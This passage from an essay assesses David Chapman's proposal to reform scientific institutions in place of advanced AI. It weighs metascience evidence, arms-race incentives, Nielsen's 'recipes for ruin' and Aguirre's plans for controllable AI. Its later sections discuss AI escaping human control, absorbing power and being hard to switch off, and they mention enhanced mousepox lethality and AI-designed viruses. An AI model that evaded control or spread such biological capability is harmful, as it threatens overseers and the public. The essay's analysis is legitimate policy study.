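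The institute picks outstanding scientists, so a simple comparison with other scientists would overstate the effect of its funding. The economists therefore compared 73 of its scientists with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes, and gave more weight to those whose records made them plausible choices for the institute. They estimated that Howard Hughes funding raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number that ranked in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The funded scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, as one would expect of people taking bigger risks.

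This is encouraging for Chapman, but the institute may have chosen scientists for promise that doesn't appear in a publication record. It also funded them generously, so the study can't separate the effect of freedom from the effect of money. Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham (2023) tried to separate the two in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* by offering American academics hypothetical grants of randomly varied size and length. Longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks, but only if they already had tenure, and grant design generally had small effects. Answers about hypothetical grants are weaker evidence than real careers, but they suggest that the Howard Hughes result may owe a good deal to the choice of scientists.

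Even taken at face value, the result falls short of "radical" progress. If every scientist responded as well as this elite did, and twice as many top papers meant twice as much useful technology, the gain would be one doubling, worth about 13 years on the model above.

### Recent experiments with institutions

Governments have begun to test such reforms. Britain set up a Metascience Unit in 2024 to run experiments on research funding. Some funders are testing a method in which applicants review one another's proposals, so the supply of reviewers grows with the number of applications. Trials like this can quickly show whether decisions become cheaper, faster or fairer. The effect on discoveries takes much longer to appear, and may be hard to detect if a few rare breakthroughs account for most of the value of research. Michael Nielsen and Kanjun Qiu discuss the general problem in *The trouble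 in comparing different approaches to science funding* (2022).

Other reformers have built new institutions. The Arc Institute in California, founded in 2021, gives its lead scientists eight years of funding to study what they like. In September 2025 a team from Arc and Stanford University reported that it had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses. Arc looks a lot like what Chapman wants, but there is no comparison group to show what the same scientists would have done elsewhere, and the virus work relied on AI. The model was specialised, so it probably counts as the narrow AI he allows, but a tool that designs viruses is a poor example of safe narrow AI.

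In December 2025 the US National Science Foundation announced Tech Labs, a plan to fund independent research teams outside the usual university grants. It is too early for results. Metascience's clearest success so far is the reform of psychology, according to Nintil's *Limits and Possibilities of Metascience*. Over several decades, researchers noticed that their statistical methods and publishing habits were producing false findings, and a reform movement eventually changed those practices across the field. This shows that a scientific community can repair itself, though slowly, but more reliable results do not necessarily mean faster discoveries.

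### When AI meets the same institutions

AI is putting more pressure on the institutions Chapman wants to repair. Writing a grant proposal used to take weeks, which limited how many people sent in. Geraint Rees of University College London warned in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose 'existential threat' to how grants are awarded* that AI agents will write and submit applications by themselves. If applications to UKRI rose by half and its budget stayed the same, the success rate would fall from 19% to under 13%.

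Funders have responded by rationing applications. In 2025 NIH limited each researcher to six a year, after one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The European Research Council made applicants with low scores wait longer before reapplying, which Munger describes with some scorn in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions*. He had predicted a surge of at least 50% above the trend in social science. These rules protect reviewers but add to the obstacles researchers face.

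In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that something similar could happen throughout research. They begin with what they call the production-progress paradox. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they accept, stayed constant or slowed. If producing papers isn't what holds science back, tools that produce them faster won't help, and may do harm by making good work harder to find. They also worry that scientists use AI software they don't understand, and that accurate predictions from a flawed theory can discourage people from looking for a better one.

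Later evidence supports part of this. In January 2026, Qianyue Hao and colleagues reported in *Nature* on 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but research that used AI covered about a 5% narrower range of topics. More productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI, so the tools may account for only part of the difference in output. James Evans, a co-author, nevertheless told a University of Chicago podcast that AI may be a way out of the slowdown.

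The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that they answer the wrong question. A commenter on *How AI could slow scientific progress*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about their essay, pointed out that the essay opens with AI company leaders' predictions about future systems that could do science themselves, but then discusses what happens when human scientists use tools like today's. The commenter thought this topic worthwhile but the framing misleading.

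The reply is correct about the essay's scope, and it has become more important since 2025. AI has recently solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve, and a change in how many papers humans write could not explain those results. But medical findings from AI systems that do science themselves would still go to the same regulators and hospitals, so some of the institutional limits would remain.

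The essay partly supports Chapman's argument and partly weakens it. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with him that institutions are the bottleneck, and Vaesen (2026), in *Epilogue*, likewise thinks AI makes systemic reform of science more urgent. But if AI does more good in a well-organised system, reform also strengthens the case for AI.

### What the progress is for

Reform may bring only a modest gain, but how much that matters depends on what people want from progress, the subject of the book's last chapter. In "A one-bit future", Chapman complains that superintelligence scenarios reduce the future to two possibilities, infinitely good or infinitely bad. He thinks nobody can reason about either or act toward it, whereas messy futures, good in some ways and bad in others, are probably more likely and easier to influence. A reform that brings cures a decade sooner no longer looks trivial when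 it isn't compared with an infinitely good future.

"Cozy futurism" is about material wants. Chapman suggests that most people wouldn't care if they learned that flying cars would never arrive, and asks what they do care about. José Luis Ricón had already used the phrase in 2020. In *Cozy futurism*, Ricón (2021) contrasts enthusiasm for space colonies and telescopes on the moon with a futurism that starts from particular problems, such as climate change or badly planned cities.

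This weakens the case for speed in some fields more than in others. People can happily wait for a flying car, but not for a drug to treat their fatal lung disease, so a cozy future would still need a great deal of fast science.

In "Meaningful futurism" he adds that a future people would like has to be meaningful as well as comfortable. He invites readers to imagine one, because he thinks nobody can bring about such a future without imagining it. Faster research, with or without AI, could cure the lung disease, but the patient would still have to decide what to do with the extra years.

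## How readers responded and what can be said against the proposal

The book drew little response, most of it about the dangers Chapman describes. Hardly anyone mentioned his ideas about science. The book's publicity may be part of the reason. The question in the blurb on Chapman's site is whether people can have the benefits of technological breakthroughs without the risks. That is the subject of the fourth chapter, but the answer given in the blurb is the seven protective actions from the third.

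### What readers discussed

When the web version came out, it drew 13 comments on an online forum where many members worry about AI. One reviewer particularly liked Chapman's suggestion that governments strengthen the rules on collecting data and treat AI-generated content as a consumer hazard, like a carcinogen in a product. The reviewer noted that many such consumer protection efforts had succeeded before, and that people can work on them without the skills needed for alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But the reviewer thought Chapman was too quick to dismiss that theory as abstract, and suspected he did so partly to win over readers who distrust extreme pessimism. The complaint is reasonable, since consumer law would be little help if somebody built a superintelligence anyway.

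Another commenter praised the chapter on Scary AI, especially its discussion of the different forms agency can take, and was more worried about recommender systems after reading it, though not "fully sold". A third rejected Chapman's claim that nobody has found a scenario with a good outcome. This commenter argued that predictions of catastrophe have a poor record, that most new technologies matter less than people expect, and that AI may naturally learn the same basic concepts as humans, which would make it easier to align. These are reasons for hope, but the commenter didn't describe the specific path to a good future that Chapman had asked for.

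In January 2025, a member of the community site MetaFilter posted a link to the book under the title *Moderate apocalypses* (chavenet, 2025). Of the 21 comments, one welcomed a "measured" treatment and several were scathing. One reader complained that Chapman counts web advertising, corporate behaviour and various social ills as AI, and took him for a veteran of an earlier generation of AI who resents the success of neural networks. Another found him plausible until he reached politics, a subject this reader knew better, and thought he underestimates how well people adapt and has a crude idea of how political institutions work. That would also be a problem for the science proposal, which depends on changing public institutions, but nobody in the thread discussed it. A further objection, that AI isn't really powerful, looks weaker now.

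The Goodreads page for Chapman's book has ten ratings, seven of them four or five stars, and three reviews, all from 2024. One reviewer, Brigitte Gemme, listed among her main lessons that people greatly exaggerate the prospect of AI curing diseases by making science more productive. She called this prospect a mirage that makes people complacent about the harm AI already does. She didn't mention Chapman's plan for repairing research, so the objections below come mostly from writing on related questions rather than from critics of the plan.

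### Competition

On the forum, one commenter argued that if AI will have a massive impact, it is individually rational to race to build it, even though everyone would be better off if nobody did. Another asked how it could be rational to race toward something very likely to kill you.

An example with invented numbers shows when each of them is right. Two rivals are deciding whether to build powerful AI. If only one builds it, the builder gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both build it, neither gains an advantage. Each would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The table gives the average result for one rival, A.

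| | High risk: 20% with one builder, 25% with two | Low risk: 5% with one builder, 6% with two |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only A builds | −10 | +5 |
| Only the other builds | −30 | −15 |
| Both build | −25 | −6 |

When the risk is low, A does better by building, whether or not the other side does. The same is true for the other side, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had. When the risk is high, A has no reason to build alone, but still does better by building if the other side is, because the other side has already created most of the danger. An agreement not to build is then much easier to keep, provided both sides believe the risk is high and can check on each other.

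One forum member proposed a treaty modelled on nuclear non-proliferation treaties, but feared that new technology would get around it and that monitoring would be too complex. Another thought that only a huge disaster, short of extinction, could create enough momentum for a ban.

Better laboratories do little to weaken the motive to race. A country can usually buy a cancer drug that its rival discovers, so countries race mainly for profit and military power. Chapman acknowledges this side of the problem. A page near the end of his book is titled "The inescapable: politics", and on an earlier page, according to the *Fluidity* listing, he warns that people may have missed their chance to switch off AI systems capable of wrecking civilization. That warning is hard to reconcile with his advice to shut AI down.

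He also hopes to reduce the incentive to build AI by giving it a bad name. He argues that most of the money for AI research comes from the advertising industry, which may be paying mainly to improve its image. That explanation fits 2023 better than the present. OpenAI and Anthropic make their money by selling AI, so they have much more at stake than their image and would presumably fight harder to protect their business.

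The best reply on Chapman's behalf is that only half of his proposal, giving up AI, requires countries to cooperate. A country that repairs its research system benefits whether or not its rivals do the same, and becomes a stronger competitor.

Anthony Aguirre instead argues that the prize is an illusion. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he says that a system beyond human control would absorb power instead of giving it to whoever built it, so a race between the United States and China would only determine which of them superintelligence "gets first". If both governments believed this, neither would want to win, and they would hardly need a treaty. But a government that trusts its own engineers to keep control would still want to win. Aguirre proposes that the United States instead pursue something like the Apollo programme to develop security mechanisms built into computer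 chips, mathematical proofs that an AI system has features such as a working off switch, and verifiably secure software.

### Slow institutions and fast machines

Timon Ruban, another Goodreads reviewer, wrote in April 2024 that many of the book's claims already seemed out of date, a few months after the paperback appeared. Research institutions change far more slowly than AI does. In psychology, metascience's clearest success, the main reforms took roughly ten years to spread after the field's crisis of confidence began around 2011. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, guessed that superintelligence was most likely one to three decades away, though he held the view weakly. If it comes at the early end of that range, reform at psychology's pace could be too late to offer an alternative.

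Not every reform has to be that slow, since a funder can change how it awards grants within a year. More importantly, Chapman doesn't need reform to happen faster than AI development. Reformers can take their time if governments restrain AI, and even a quick reform of laboratories won't remove the danger if governments don't. The danger therefore depends on whether governments can act soon enough, and they are slow as well. Aguirre describes present governance as slow to respond, often captured by special interests and increasingly distrusted. He hopes that AI can help, for instance by tracing a claim back to the raw data so that people can see why they should believe it.

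The more painful effect of delay is on people who are ill now. Aguirre admits that doing without the most powerful AI would postpone cures, which he calls "a real cost". He replies that if humanity waits until it knows how to build such systems safely, almost everyone will still get the benefits, whereas a mistake made in haste could be irreversible.

"Almost everyone" leaves out those who die in the meantime. Suppose powerful AI would bring cures ten years sooner, and these would prevent half of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. Waiting would then mean 300 million more deaths, just under 4% of the people now alive. On a bare count of lives, waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by about four percentage points or more. This crude count makes waiting look worse than it is, because it leaves out future generations and treats an old person's death from disease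 as equal to a child's death in a catastrophe.

The same calculation weakens Chapman's case more than Aguirre's, because Chapman is mostly concerned with disasters on the scale of the world wars, which he thinks are more likely than extinction, according to the *Fluidity* summary of his page on social collapse. The Second World War killed perhaps 70 million people. In this example, another such war, even if it were certain, would kill fewer people than a ten-year wait for cures. Counting deaths ignores the misery and loss of freedom that come with war and dictatorship, and the medical benefit is a generous guess. Still, if AI would deliver cures on this scale, moderate catastrophes alone could hardly justify giving them up. Chapman would have to rely on the risk of extinction, which he prefers to leave aside, or on his doubts that AI would deliver the cures.

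### Dangerous knowledge

Nielsen, a physicist who has also written a book on neural networks, is no longer sure that faster science is good, which the objections so far assume. He describes a crisis in which he came to see science and technology themselves as the fundamental threat, because deeper understanding of the world gives small groups more power to do damage as well as good.

Nielsen is particularly afraid of what he calls "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions that a few people with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic harm to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. But researchers have already accidentally made mousepox, a virus that infects mice, far more lethal, and later work made it deadly even to vaccinated animals. Some people worry that a similar change would work on smallpox. Nielsen expects that somebody will eventually discover such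 a recipe if research continues under existing institutions.

He offers this as a judgement rather than a proof. He thinks people's views on the question depend a good deal on their training, and suspects that economists have a weaker sense than physicists of how much hidden potential the physical world holds. His example is Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert who had taught physics and chemistry and was sure the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy's mistake shows that experts can miss a danger that depends on new physics, but not how many more such dangers there are.

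If Nielsen is right, Chapman's plan for radical progress would lead to the recipes sooner, with or without AI. His advice to stop obstructing scientists could make matters worse, because safety reviews are among the obstacles. A funder who lets researchers follow their curiosity also gives up some control over where it leads.

Chapman could point out that Nielsen says he would probably leave this worry to future generations if superintelligence weren't on the horizon, because people have so far coped surprisingly well with the problems technology creates. Nielsen believes superintelligence would greatly speed up the discovery of recipes for ruin by removing many of the bottlenecks in research, though new ones would appear. The objection therefore counts more heavily against using AI to speed up science than against reforming grants. On the model in the previous section, doubling researchers'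 effectiveness would eventually put technology about 13 years ahead, so dangerous discoveries would also come about 13 years early, but not all at once.

The order of discoveries also matters. Nielsen points out that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends partly on what else people have already developed. Long-range missiles, for example, would be less dangerous if an effective shield already existed. A reformed research system could therefore put defences first, such as by funding vaccines and ways to detect new diseases before work that makes viruses more dangerous. But somebody would have to set those priorities, so Chapman would need to make an exception to getting out of scientists' way. Nielsen also allows that some recipes may have no practical defence, in which case the only protection would be to suppress the research that leads to them.

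### Keeping the tools

Chapman relies mainly on better institutions for progress, with narrow AI as an exception, while Aguirre relies mainly on controllable AI. Aguirre also gives a rough test of which systems to avoid, which Chapman's label "Scary AI" does not provide. The test is based on how autonomous, general and capable a system is. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable, so it poses little danger. Systems that combine two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and need careful management. Aguirre would prohibit systems that fully combine all three.

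This test deals with general-purpose chatbots better than a choice between narrow AI and superintelligence does, because a chatbot can be very general without acting on its own. Autonomy is still a matter of degree, though, and developers can gradually increase it in a permitted system. For systems that do act on their own, Aguirre wants a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already work this way. Programmers can prove that short programs meet such a guarantee, but doing so for a large AI system is, as he says, very ambitious.

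Aguirre's plan does little about Chapman's greatest fear. Recommender systems would pass the test, and Aguirre expects companies to go further and generate addictive content for each user. He suggests laws on privacy and manipulation, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests first, but admits that society's record with social media "does not bode well". Keep The Future Human answers "maybe" to the question of whether people can manage powerful tools of this kind. Chapman would presumably find this too little assurance for systems he thinks are already doing serious harm.

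Aguirre and Chapman also differ on who should organise the research. Aguirre suggests a national programme of AI-assisted science run by the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the NIH. A reformer like Chapman would see this as giving new tools to the same funders whose habits slow science down.

Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers interviewed experts and wrote two scenarios for a world of controllable AI, with timelines and trade-offs, for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the long-term future of technology. In "Tool AI", people get many of the benefits they expect from artificial general intelligence by using advanced systems with limited agency. In "d/acc", short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration, many groups drive progress from the bottom up and prioritise technologies that protect people. The d/acc scenario addresses Nielsen's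 worry more directly than anything in Chapman's plan.

The scenarios also partly answer Chapman's complaint that writers on AI describe only bad futures in detail. A plausible story isn't evidence that events will follow it, so the institute asked forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus about milestones in both scenarios, with $5,000 in prizes for the best comments. Aguirre, Adam Marblestone and Ben Reinhardt were among the experts who advised on the Tool AI scenario. Marblestone and Reinhardt run organisations that support ambitious research outside the usual university system. The institute doesn't present its advisers as endorsing the result, but Marblestone and Reinhardt's involvement suggests that people who build new research institutions don't necessarily see those institutions as a substitute for AI.
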